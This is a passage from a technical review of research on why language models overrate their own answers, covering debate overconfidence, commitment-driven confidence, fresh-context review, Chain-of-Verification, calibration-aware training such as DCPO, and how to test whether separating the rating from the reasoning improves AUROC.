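Escalation appeared when two copies of the model discussed the decision over three rounds of messages. After bad results, they escalated in 46.2% of cases when one copy made the decision and the other advised, and in 99.2% when they decided as equals. The earlier investment was $10 million, the same as when the model decided alone, so the amount already spent can't explain the difference. The discussion might explain it, because each copy could see its own earlier arguments and may have tried to agree with its partner.

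These percentages are also uncertain. The paper gives the average share of money for one division as 0.462 in the unequal pairs and 0.992 in the equal pairs, but 0.487 overall. The two groups have almost the same number of cases, so the overall average should be about 0.73. The group averages are identical to the escalation rates, so someone may have copied the wrong column.

In a final experiment, the model played an executive who had supported a failing division for over 20 years. It gave that division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget. The character's stock options depended on the division, he feared for his job, and he was getting divorced and had a child's college tuition to pay. The prompt also described him as confronting sunk costs. Barkett and colleagues had no comparison condition without these details, so they couldn't measure how much each one contributed. Supporting the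 division could also have been sensible for someone whose savings depended on it, and a model that plays a stubborn character won't necessarily stick to its own answers.

Malberg and colleagues also found little general attachment to past investments. GPT-4o scored 0.12 for escalation of commitment, compared with 0.60 for anchoring. On the disposition effect, the tendency to keep losing investments and sell winning ones, the models' average scores were strongly negative, meaning they tended to change instead. The scores come from different tests, so their sizes are only roughly comparable, but a strong sunk-cost effect should have made the models hold on to losing investments.

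These decisions were all about money in a story, and a model may not treat the tokens in a reasoning chain as a cost. The lack of escalation in o4-mini's investments therefore doesn't rule out a sunk-cost effect in self-rating, though it removes one reason to expect one.

### A rating that rises with every speech

A debate comes closer to self-rating, because the model repeatedly estimates its own chance of success while it does more work. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models debated six policy motions in pairs. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. After every speech, the model privately rated its probability of winning from 0 to 100. The table shows the average rating in each version.

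| Version of the debate | After opening | After rebuttal | After final speech | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 10.3 |
| Two copies of a model, described as equally capable | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 11.1 |
| Two copies, told that the chance of winning is 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 7.1 |

Only one side can win, so the two sides' ratings of their own chances should average 50% in every round. All of the rise is therefore inflation, even though the AI judges often disagreed about who had won. In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides gave themselves at least a 75% chance of winning, which Prasad and Nguyen also call a logical impossibility. That claim is too strong for a single debate, because each side rated itself before seeing the other's latest speech, and two sides with different information can both be reasonably optimistic.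 But reasonable ratings would still average 50% across many debates.

Each speech added arguments as well as effort, so the rise of about five points per speech could come from the arguments, even though it looks like a sunk-cost effect. Each model also rated its confidence after writing its latest speech but before seeing its opponent's, so it had always seen one more speech from its own side. It had seen one of its own and none of its opponent's after the opening, and three and two after the final speech. This imbalance shrank in proportion as confidence grew, so the number of speeches on each side doesn't explain the rise. The model may still have found its own rebuttals more convincing than they were.

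Other versions of the experiment fit a sunk-cost account badly. When the prompt asked models to consider how their opponent could win as well as how they could, confidence rose only about 3 points over the debate, from 67.0 to 70.1, although the models still wrote all three speeches and so put in at least as much effort. Considering contrary reasons reduced overconfidence in people too, but this doesn't show that it works the same way in models. Confidence rose 6.7 points when models were told that they faced a highly skilled opponent. On a sunk-cost account, ratings should also keep rising as effort accumulates, but among models told that their chance of winning was 50%, confidence rose 5.8 points after the rebuttal and only 1.3 after the final speech, and the second increase could be due to chance.

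The 50% figure is also the closest thing here to an anchor for a self-rating. It lowered the average opening estimate by 14 points, and o3-mini gave exactly 50 every time. But the figure was correct, so following it was justified. A test of anchoring would need an arbitrary number in its place.

The experimenters assigned the sides, so the models had not chosen the positions they came to overrate. That counts against an explanation that requires a free choice, but not against self-consistency, because the models still wrote the speeches themselves. Prasad and Nguyen tried adding a fourth round to test the effect of length, but most models had trouble staying coherent, and the result was inconclusive.

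### An experiment on effort alone

A sunk-cost claim requires an experiment that changes the length of a reasoning chain while holding its evidence fixed. None of the studies discussed so far did this. When Yoon and colleagues made models continue after "Wait,", the models could add arguments or find mistakes. Rodionov and colleagues added irrelevant text and found more ratings at the top of the scale, but the model had not written that text as work on the problem.

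The experiment could work as follows:

1. Have a model answer several hundred questions, and keep each chain and answer.
2. Make versions two and four times as long by restating steps that the chain already contains. Add no new arguments, doubts or mentions of the answer, and keep the last few sentences the same.
3. Make control versions of the same lengths by adding irrelevant text outside the chain, to measure the effect of a longer prompt.
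4. Ask for a rating with the same instruction each time. Present every chain once as the model's own work and once as another model's.
5. Remove the final answer from each chain and have a separate model work out the answer from what remains. If its accuracy changes with length, the versions don't contain equal evidence.

The answers are the same in every version, so any rise in the average rating is inflation. A sunk-cost effect would make the rating rise as the model's own chain of reasoning gets longer, and rise more than it does with irrelevant text or another model's chain of the same length. Self-consistency would produce a gap between the ratings for the model's own chains and those for another model's, but the gap would be the same at every length. Conditioning on text would raise the rating only if restating the steps made the answer more predictable, which the experimenter can check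 from the token probabilities.

A fairly small experiment could detect even a small effect of length. If the change in rating between the short and long versions of a chain has a standard deviation of 15 points across questions, 400 questions give a standard error of 15/√400 = 0.75 points and a 95% margin of about 1.5 points. If the ratings differed by less than that, any sunk-cost effect would be too small to matter for most uses.

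Repeating parts of a chain may make it look like the work of a confused model, which could lower the rating and hide a sunk-cost effect. Another method could keep the text the same and change only the stated effort, such as whether the chain took ten seconds or ten minutes to write. But the model might treat a long writing time as a sign that the question is hard, so neither method is sufficient alone.

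The results on short answers limit how much a sunk-cost effect can explain. In the latitude experiment, Gemma's first reply was a single letter in a fixed phrase, which took almost no effort, yet seeing it again raised Gemma's confidence by 21 points. Sunk cost might inflate confidence further after a long chain of reasoning, but an increase of this size doesn't require it.

### Ownership and predictable text

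Self-consistency fits the latitude experiment better than the other explanations, because the effect depended on the named author. But it is hard to define in advance when a model "treats the answer as its own". Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found inflation for options the model hadn't chosen, simply because they were in the assistant turn, while Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model it had written a patch barely mattered. If ownership can mean either the answer's position or its real author, depending on the result, the explanation is difficult to refute. Researchers need to define ownership before the experiment, for example as "the answer appears in the assistant turn and nothing in the prompt denies authorship".

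Conditioning on text has a clearer mechanism, in which the chain converges on an answer, and there is better evidence that it affects token probabilities. But predictability doesn't explain why the named author mattered in the latitude experiment. It also explains less about stated confidence, where the model judges the answer instead of writing it. A percentage such as "95%" can also become predictable if confident text usually comes before high percentages, but that is a claim about the rating rather than the answer, and it needs a separate test.

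The two explanations can both be true. A model learns to predict text in which speakers mostly agree with themselves, so it may continue its own message consistently without anything like a person's wish to appear consistent. Self-consistency would then be an effect of conditioning on text that includes a label for the author. An experiment can test whether changing that label changes the rating when the words stay the same, without settling whether the model has motives or what they are.

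### Confidence as readiness to commit

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, by Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind, challenges the assumption made so far that a stated rating is an estimate, perhaps a biased one, of whether the answer is right. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence without knowing that another task would follow. They then saw each answer again, with their reasoning chain if they were reasoning models, and decided whether to commit to it or abstain. Committing would send the answer to a fictitious user, and abstaining would replace it with "I don't know".

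The study compares how well the same ratings predict two things:

gap = AUROC for the decision to commit − AUROC for correctness.

Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, stated confidence predicted whether the model would later commit to an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16. For example, ratings that put a right answer above a wrong one in 60% of pairs would typically put an answer the model later committed to above one it abandoned in about 76%. The average gap was about as large in reasoning models as in ordinary ones. For confidence measured from token probabilities, it was close to zero.

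A gap between how well stated confidence predicts a model's decisions and how well it predicts correctness doesn't by itself show that stated confidence measures something other than correctness. Suppose the rating is only the model's imperfect estimate of being right, and the model commits to an answer whenever the rating is above 70%. The rating then predicts the decision perfectly but predicts correctness only as well as the model's knowledge allows, so the gap would be large.

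Kumaran tested this possibility by removing the part of the ratings that token-probability confidence could explain. In the four ordinary models, on two sets of questions each, what remained still predicted the decision to commit (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness no better than chance (median AUROC 0.49). So stated confidence appears to contain a component that predicts commitment but not correctness. This interpretation assumes that token probabilities capture most of the evidence about correctness, which is reasonable for the ordinary models. In the reasoning models, the probabilities of the final answer captured very little of that evidence, so removing them is a much weaker test.

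Measurements of internal activity in Gemma 4 31B support the same conclusion. A simple classifier read this activity immediately after the answer, before any mention of abstaining. It predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but whether the answer was correct with only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the signal about commitment appeared after the model answered. When Kumaran changed the internal activity in a direction specific to low stated confidence, the model abstained more often, which is evidence that the link is causal.

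Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 7B compute their stated confidence while answering and retrieve it when asked. If so, the model's readiness to commit to its answer may already be part of the rating before the prompt asks for it.

This fits self-consistency, because a model ready to stand by its answer should rate it highly. But the commitment study never credited an answer to another model, so it can't show that the component is specific to the model's own answers. It also doesn't show inflation, which AUROC can miss. Stated confidence still contained some information about correctness, and so did the decisions, since models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones.

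If a model's confidence rating partly reflects its readiness to commit to an answer, a rating of 90% doesn't mean the answer has a 90% chance of being right, though it may help predict what the model will do next. Training that rewards decisive replies, or anything else that makes a model more willing to answer, could then raise its ratings without making it more accurate. Kumaran suggests training as a possible cause but did not test it.

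Arkes and Hutzel found that people can persist with a failing project without overestimating its chance of success, and a model might likewise keep an answer without becoming more confident in it. Experiments that measure only whether a model keeps its answer therefore give direct evidence of commitment but only indirect evidence of confidence. This applies to the authorship result in the latitude experiment, which is a rate of switching. It also means a developer can't validate a rating by checking that the model sticks to its highly rated answers. A rating could predict which answers the model keeps with an AUROC of 0.9 and still be nearly useless for finding mistakes, so the developer has to test it on answers independently known to be right or wrong.

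## Separating the reasoning from the rating

A developer who wants a less inflated rating can change what the model sees when it rates its answer. The reasoning chain, the answer and the label marking them as the model's own can each push the rating up, and a different prompt can leave some of them out. But the chain may also contain the best evidence about whether the answer is right, so removing more text doesn't always give a better rating.

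### Six arrangements

The table lists the arrangements from least to most separated. The token counts are invented for illustration and assume 60 tokens for the question and answer, 2,000 for the chain, 40 for the instruction and 5 for the rating.

| Arrangement | What the rater sees | Source of inflation removed | Evidence lost | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same reply | Question, chain and answer, as its own work | None | None | 5 written |
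| Later turn | Usually the same text, followed by a new request | Little | None, unless the system drops the chain | 40 read, 5 written |
| Answer moved to the user turn | Question, answer and any earlier messages left in | The label that marks the answer as its own | The chain, if only the answer moves | 100 read, 5 written |
| Fresh context with the chain | Question, chain and answer, with no author named | The label and the rest of the conversation | Earlier files and requirements | 2,100 read, 5 written |
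| Fresh context without the chain | Question and answer | The pull of the chain as well | Every calculation and doubt in the chain | 100 read, 5 written, plus about 2,000 if it solves the problem again |
| Different model | Whichever text the developer supplies | Familiarity with its own style, and some shared mistakes | Whatever the author knew and the rater doesn't | As above, at the other model's price |

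Asking for the rating in a later turn takes little extra computation, because the server can store its computations for text it has already processed. Khullar and colleagues warn developers that the ratings will probably be worse than with a fresh context, since a later turn brought only a small part of the improvement. Some systems also delete hidden reasoning from earlier messages, so asking in a later turn may remove the reasoning without the developer noticing.

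In experiments by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, moving the answer to the user turn lowered ratings considerably. Their prompt contained only the question, the answer and the request, so it was also a fresh context. Moving the answer differs from starting a fresh context only when earlier messages stay in the conversation. Changing the format also leaves most miscalibration in place. When the researchers measured the probabilities of answer letters, training models to follow instructions raised calibration error (ECE) by an average of 13.1 points, while the chat format added only 2.7.

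A fresh context also helps because it is short. Rodionov and colleagues removed the last 64 tokens of nearly finished reasoning chains and had the model regenerate them. With only the problem in the prompt, the model ended its reasoning in 21% of cases and wrote "Alternatively" in 17%. With 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text added, those figures were 46% and 5%. A rater that inherits a long conversation may therefore check less before giving a rating.

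A second model's ratings can be poor even if it avoids the mistakes of the model that wrote the answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) scored answers to school maths problems by how well a second model could predict the first model's text. Over eight pairs of models, the average AUROC was 0.663 for the full chain and 0.618 for the final answer's tokens alone. Asking whether the answer was true gave 0.463, worse than chance.

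All six arrangements show the rater the answer, so it can still anchor the rating. Hiding the answer requires a different kind of check, in which the rater answers a question of its own before anyone compares the results.

### The clock problem in three arrangements

The clock example shows what each arrangement asks of the rater. These prompts are illustrations, not tested wording. The first asks for everything in one reply:

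> How many times do the two hands of a clock overlap between noon and midnight, counting noon but not midnight? Explain your reasoning, then give your answer and the chance, from 0% to 100%, that it is right.

The model answers 12 and gives 95%, as before. Everything it has written supports 12, and it has considered no other answer.

The second prompt goes into a fresh context and includes the chain:

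> Here are a question, a proposed answer and the working behind it. [The clock question.] Answer: 12. Working: the minute hand passes the hour hand once an hour, and there are twelve hours. Name the first false step, if there is one. Then give the chance that the answer is right.

A careful rater can test the step one hour at a time. After 11:00, the minute hand doesn't catch the hour hand until midnight, which doesn't count, so the step is false. The rater can discover this without working out the right answer. But the step sounds as plausible as it did the first time, so a careless rater may accept it.

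The third prompt leaves the chain out:

> Here are a question and a proposed answer. [The clock question.] Answer: 12. Work out whether this is right, then give the chance that it is.

This rater doesn't start from the false step, but it has to work out the answer itself. The minute hand turns 360 degrees an hour and the hour hand 30, so the minute hand gains 330 degrees an hour and needs 360/330 hours, or about 65 minutes, to catch up. Twelve hours contain exactly 11 such intervals, so the rating for 12 should be close to zero. Working this out takes about as much work as answering the question. The answer 12 looks right, and if the prompt asked only for a number, the rater could do little more than judge it by that.

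### Cross-Context Review

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a model finds more errors when it reviews work in a fresh context. Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each piece contained five planted errors: a wrong fact, a contradiction, something that would fail in its intended setting, something a reader would misunderstand, and an omission. For example, one function for counting business days treated Saturday as a working day.

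Opus reviewed each of the 30 pieces three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews. A program compared its findings with the 150 planted errors by line number, shared keywords and error type. Precision is the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, recall is the share of planted errors found, and F1 combines the two.

| Where the review took place | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 in each run |
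|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original session, first review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% | 25.7, 28.6, excluded |
| Original session, second review with the first in view | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 18.7, 22.5, 23.9 |
| Fresh context, with the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 23.8, 20.8, 26.9 |
| Fresh context, with the piece alone | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | 37.2, 25.0, 23.7 |

The fresh review of the piece alone did significantly better than the second review in the original session (p = 0.004), but not significantly better than the first review in that session (p = 0.26) or the fresh review with the request (p = 0.057).

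The first version of the paper claimed an advantage over all three but tested only the first run. The second version also excludes one run of the original-session review, because 92% of that run's findings appear word for word in the script that wrote the result files, and Song can't confirm that they are unedited model output. Including the run would make all three differences significant, so the claim of an advantage over all three depends on data that nobody can verify, and the other runs lack raw output too.

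Even the comparison that holds up has confounds. Opus wrote its original-session reviews in Korean and its fresh ones in English. Writing in English might have helped it reason, but might also have lowered its score, because the program compared its findings with Korean descriptions. The second reviewer could also read the first review. If it tended to list new problems instead of repeating old ones, its score would fall even if it had no bias towards its own work.

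The experiment is only indirect evidence about self-ratings. Song counted errors and collected no confidence figures, so the results can't show inflated confidence. The errors were also planted, so the model had not reasoned its way to them as it would to its own mistakes. The best condition hid the original request, but a model rating an answer has to see the question. The closest equivalent, a fresh context that included the request, scored 3.3 points below the first review in the original session, although Song did not test that difference.

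A fresh review takes little compute. It processes about 5,000 tokens, while the session that produced the work often holds more than 50,000. Song used fresh sessions to review the paper too. One found 15 errors, and a later one found 10 problems with the references, including wrong or invented author names in 7 of 15 entries. The paper's first version still credited another study with figures that the study doesn't contain. Starting a fresh context can remove the model's attachment to a claim, but the model still needs the source to check that claim.

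### Checking an answer without seeing it

An earlier method hides the draft itself from the checker. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had Llama 65B correct its own factual mistakes in four steps:

1. Draft an answer, such as a list of politicians born in New York.
2. Write questions that test the draft, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
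3. Answer those questions.
4. Rewrite the draft to fit the answers.

The experiments varied what the model could see in step 3. In the joint version, the model wrote and answered the checking questions in a single prompt, with the draft in view. In the two-step version, it answered the questions in a new prompt without the draft. In the factored version, each question had its own prompt, so the answers couldn't influence one another either. A final version added a step that compared each answer with the draft.

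The table shows precision for two kinds of list and, for biographies, the percentage of facts that an automatic checker could support.

| Version | Lists from Wikidata | Lists from Wikipedia categories | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.17 | 0.12 | 55.9 |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.15 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.21 | – |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.22 | 63.7 |
| Factored, with comparison | – | – | 71.4 |

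Hiding the draft helped on every task, but on the Wikidata lists, checking with the draft in view produced much of the gain. For biographies, the largest improvement came from comparing the checking answers with the draft. The results therefore support answering the checking questions without the draft in view and bringing it back afterwards. The list tests had only 56 and 55 questions, so the difference between the two-step and factored versions could be due to chance.

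The method also removed some correct answers. On the Wikidata lists, the two-step version cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 and the average number of correct names from 0.59 to 0.38.

About 17% of the names in the drafts were right, but the model answered about 70% of the checking questions correctly. Recalling where a particular person was born is easier than naming people born in a particular city, so this gap doesn't measure bias. Blind checking is most useful when, as here, the check is easier than the original task.

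Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no questions. In the factored version, precision on the category lists was 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes-or-no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues also give examples in which ChatGPT tends to agree with the claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not it is true. A prompt that shows an answer and asks whether it is right is also a yes-or-no question. For the clock problem, a better check would be "How long after noon do the hands next overlap?" The answer, about 65 minutes, contradicts the chain, and the question doesn't contain the number 12.

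Chain-of-Verification produces a revised answer, not a rating. A developer could get a rating by counting how many checks agree with the draft, but would still have to calibrate that count on questions with known answers.

Later work suggests that a better first prompt can replace much of the checking. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) tested item-by-item verification on QUEST, the dataset the category lists came from. Asking for evidence and reasoning in the original answer gave most of the benefit with less computation, and verifying each item added a little more.

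*MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses blind checking to train a model. One copy of Llama 3.1 8B uses a set of documents to draft an answer to a question. A second breaks the draft into small questions, each paired with the answer the draft gave. A third answers each small question several times from the documents, without seeing the draft, and its most common answer is compared with the draft's. The first and third copies receive a reward of 0 if all the answers match and −1 if any differ, and both rewards update the same model.

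Li and colleagues report a substantial drop in unsupported claims, but the reward measures agreement between the two copies rather than truth. If both copies misread a figure in the same way, they still receive full reward. A draft that makes fewer claims also has fewer chances to fail.

### Training the rating separately

Training can also change how a model rates its answers without changing its input. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, showed how ordinary training makes these ratings worse. They trained Qwen3 8B on maths problems with GRPO, a standard method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that do better than the group's average. As the model learned to solve the problems, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence grew.

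One remedy is to reward good ratings as well as right answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) does this by adding a Brier score to the reward. In effect, the model receives

reward = y − (p − y)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the stated confidence.

Ma and colleagues argue that a single combined reward creates a conflict. In an overconfident model whose confidence goes up with accuracy, a change that makes right answers more likely tends to raise confidence further, while a change that improves calibration has to lower it. Their method, DCPO, therefore keeps the two goals apart:

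1. The model writes its chain and answer, then a marker, then its confidence c.
2. The chain and answer receive a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The confidence receives a reward of −|c − t|, where t is a target.
4. Each reward applies only to its own tokens, so the confidence reward never directly reinforces a line of reasoning.

The target mixes the result for this answer with the results for the whole group:

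t = λ × (share of the group that is right) + (1 − λ) × y.

Suppose five of eight sampled answers are right and λ is 0.5. The target is 0.5 × 0.625 + 0.5 = 0.81 for a right answer and 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.31 for a wrong one. Including the group's share of right answers makes the target less noisy, and including the individual result trains the model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

The table shows stated confidence averaged over five sets of competition maths problems.

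| Training of Qwen3 8B | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None of these methods | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| Combined reward with a Brier score | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

DCPO was only slightly better calibrated than the combined reward, so its main advantage is its accuracy, which was 4.3 points higher. On programming problems, DCPO also had higher average accuracy (51.5% versus 48.2%) and slightly lower average ECE (0.175 versus 0.186).

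The confidence reward is flawed because it penalizes the absolute difference from the target instead of the squared difference. In the example above, a model that can't tell which of its eight answers are right should state 0.625. But its expected penalty is 0.23 at 0.625 and only 0.19 at 0.81, so the reward encourages overconfidence. With a squared penalty, 0.625 would be best. The proof that DCPO leads to calibrated confidence assumes a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities, which absolute difference doesn't do here. The measured calibration is still good, perhaps because the group's share brings the two targets closer together.

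DCPO separates the training signals, but the model still writes its confidence in the same reply, with the whole chain in view, and both rewards change the same network. The results suggest that a model can learn to rate itself much better even in this least separated arrangement. But the experiments tested only maths and code, the subjects used in training, so they don't show that the skill carries over to other subjects.

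Other methods ask for the rating before the model answers. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence first and improves its confidence ratings and answers together. The rating takes about ten tokens, over 92% fewer than methods that answer first need to obtain one. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) uses no training. It shows the model a set of questions and, separately from answering them, asks how many it could get right, from 0 to 10.

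If the model rates its chance of being correct before it reasons or answers, there is no chain or answer to inflate the rating. But the rating estimates P(correct | question), so a model that solves the clock problem half the time should give 50%, whether it goes on to answer 11 or 12. That is enough to decide whether to send a question to a stronger model, but not to tell which of two answers to the same question is wrong.

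### When the rater needs the chain

A rater that sees only "12" has no steps to check. It can guess from how plausible the answer looks, or it can solve the problem again, which takes more computation and may introduce new mistakes. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a developer's report on a system of cooperating AI agents, makes this objection to fresh contexts. It proposes giving the verifier the narrower task of checking one claim, using the evidence for it and any requirement it has to meet. The verifier then looks for counterexamples or checks details such as dates and formulas. The report's case for this design is an argument, not a measured result.

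Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, measured how seeing the reasoning chain affects a rater's judgments. Qwen3 8B answered 500 questions from each of several tests, and ten models, including Qwen3 8B itself, judged each answer right or wrong. The table gives results for three of the judges, recalculated as shares of the right and wrong answers. Each cell shows the figure without the chain, then with it. Qwen3 8B got 23.2% of the factual questions and 94.0% of the school maths problems right.

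| Judge | Questions | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Factual | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Factual | 91% → 75% | 45% → 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Factual | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% |
| Qwen3 8B | Maths | 76% → 100% | 40% → 87% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Maths | 98% → 100% | 83% → 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Maths | 66% → 70% | 30% → 37% |

The objection is partly right. Without the reasoning chain, Qwen3 8B rejected about a quarter of its own correct maths answers. With the chain, it accepted nearly all of them, but also 87% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts matched the truth 94.6% of the time, up from 75.2%, but Tu and colleagues point out that most of the answers were correct, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored 94.0%.

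For a judge that outputs only yes or no, AUROC is the average of the share of right answers it accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. When the chain was visible, Qwen3 8B's AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.55 on factual questions and from 0.68 to 0.57 on maths. The maths figures are rough because there were only 30 wrong answers.

On factual questions, the two stronger judges used the chain to reject more wrong answers, but they also rejected more right ones. All the judges accepted more wrong answers when DeepSeek V3.1, a stronger author, wrote the chains. In another experiment, Tu and colleagues inserted true but irrelevant facts into the chains, and nearly all the judges became more likely to reject the answers. The judges were therefore responding partly to how smoothly a chain read. Inserting false facts strengthened the effect, so they were also responding to the content.

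If the rater has to solve the problem again, it should do so before it sees the first answer. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models wrong drafts for the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Even when a model recognised that the draft was wrong, its new attempt generally still resembled the draft in structure, although some models in the Nemotron family largely recovered.

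Agreement between two separate attempts can then serve as evidence that the answer is right. Suppose each attempt is right 70% of the time, the attempts are independent, and two wrong answers coincide half the time. Both attempts are right in 49% of cases, and they agree on a wrong answer in 4.5% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5). When they agree, the answer is therefore right 92% of the time (49/53.5). When they disagree, the first answer is right 45% of the time. But if a model always makes the same mistake about clock hands, its attempts will agree every time, and that agreement is not evidence that the answer is right.

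Hiding the reasoning chain from the rater is usually better for facts recalled from memory, especially when the rater is weaker, because the chain mostly restates what the model believes. The results for Qwen3 8B support this directly. Finished code can often be rated without the chain too, because the rater can inspect the code itself, as it did in the accurate fresh-context ratings Khullar and colleagues collected.

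The case for keeping the chain is strongest when a step is much easier to check than to find, as in a long proof, or when the chain contains evidence that the rater can't recreate, such as test output or a passage from a document. The maths results above partly count against this argument, but school problems are short enough to solve again, so they are a poor test of what would happen with a proof that takes hours to find.

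As a compromise, the developer can pass on the calculations, quotations and test results but remove the final answer, any statement of confidence and the sentences that argue for a conclusion. In the clock problem, the only claim left to check would be that the minute hand passes the hour hand once in every hour. The experiments that blanked out answers in chains give some reason to expect this to help, but they measured only token probabilities, so a developer would need to compare the shortened chain with the full one on problems with known answers.

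## Checking that the separation worked

Moving the rating to a fresh context will probably lower the average rating, but that drop isn't enough to show that the separation worked, even for an overconfident model. Subtracting a constant from every rating would also lower the average, and it wouldn't help anyone find the wrong answers.

### Why a lower average is not enough

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Its ratings average 0.95 for the right answers and 0.90 for the wrong ones, or 0.935 overall. One developer subtracts 0.23 from every rating. Another changes the input the model gets when it rates its answers, and the new ratings average 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones. Both corrections bring the overall average to about 0.70, but the gap between the average ratings for right and wrong answers stays at 0.05 with the first and grows to 0.50 with the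 second.

Average ratings alone don't determine AUROC, so the table is based on a simple assumed distribution of ratings. The original ratings are 1.00 for 63 right and 24 wrong answers, and 0.50 for the other 13. The second developer's ratings are 1.00 for 56 right and 4 wrong answers, and 0.25 for the other 40.

| Ratings | Right answers | Wrong answers | All answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
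| Original | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.935 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 0.23 subtracted | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.705 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Second correction | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.83 |

The two corrections have nearly the same ECE, with the subtraction's slightly better, but the difference between them matters to a user who accepts only the answers with the higher rating. That user gets 87 answers after the subtraction, 24 of them wrong, and 60 answers after the second correction, 4 of them wrong.

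Real models' ratings can also be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones. In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026), a correction fitted to known results narrowed a Llama model's ratings to between 0.56 and 0.61. The ECE was an excellent 0.021, but the AUROC was 0.481, slightly worse than chance. High accuracy doesn't guarantee useful ratings either. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 12B got 89.2% of a set of science questions right, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.509.

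### A test on the model's own answers

A useful test therefore has to compare the two arrangements on the same answers and look at right and wrong answers separately:

1. Collect questions with known answers, similar to those the system will face. Have the model answer them under its normal settings, and save every chain and answer.
2. Rate each saved answer in the original arrangement and again in the separated one, with the same wording and scale.
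3. Split the ratings by whether the answer was right, and average each group.
4. For each arrangement, report the mean rating minus accuracy, the ECE and the AUROC.
5. Draw new samples of questions from the original set many times, with repeats allowed, and recompute the difference in AUROC each time. The spread shows how much of the difference could be chance.

The test should use answers the model wrote itself, because answers from another source might not show the inflation that Khullar and colleagues found when models rated their own patches. Answers from another source are still useful as a control. If a fresh context improves the accuracy of their ratings just as much, the gain probably comes from a better prompt and has little to do with authorship.

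The number of wrong answers limits the precision of each AUROC. In the example, the 95% margin of error is about 0.08 with 30 wrong answers out of 100, and about 0.04 with 100 out of 333. Checking some of the highly rated answers marked wrong by hand also helps, in case an automatic grader rejected them only for their format.

A rise in AUROC is the best sign that the separation worked. If the average rating falls and AUROC stays the same, subtracting a fixed amount from each rating would have done as much without a second call. If AUROC falls, the rater has probably lost evidence it needed, and restoring the calculations from the chain may help.

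### Earlier scores left in the context

A fresh context can still contain text that biases the rater. Some systems rate an answer, ask for a revision if the score is low, then rate the new version with the old score still in the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such scores on eight models that graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. One prompt contained only the task, the text and the grading criteria. Another also described the text as a revision and gave a previous score, drawn at random from 0 to 3.99. Texts needed a score of 4 to pass, so every previous score implied a rejection.

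Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw a previous score. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude's pass rate also fell by 22 percentage points. The models weren't told that the previous scores were random, so giving them some weight was reasonable, but a developer who shows a model the previous score doesn't get an independent second rating.

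It isn't clear that this is anchoring in the strict sense, because a previous score of 1.0 should then pull the new score down further than a 3.9 does. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average fell from 5.00 to 4.36, and the size of the previous score made almost no difference. On one summary, however, its score rose by about 0.27 for each point of the previous score. The models may have responded partly to the number and partly to being told that someone had rejected the text.

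Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on messages from a company's compliance system, which people had sorted into three categories. An earlier classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of these (21.62%) without the earlier label in the prompt, but only 25 (11.26%) with it. For another 219 messages, which the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 a wrong label and presented it as the classifier's. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 of these messages correctly without a label in the prompt, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of the 167 (10.18%).

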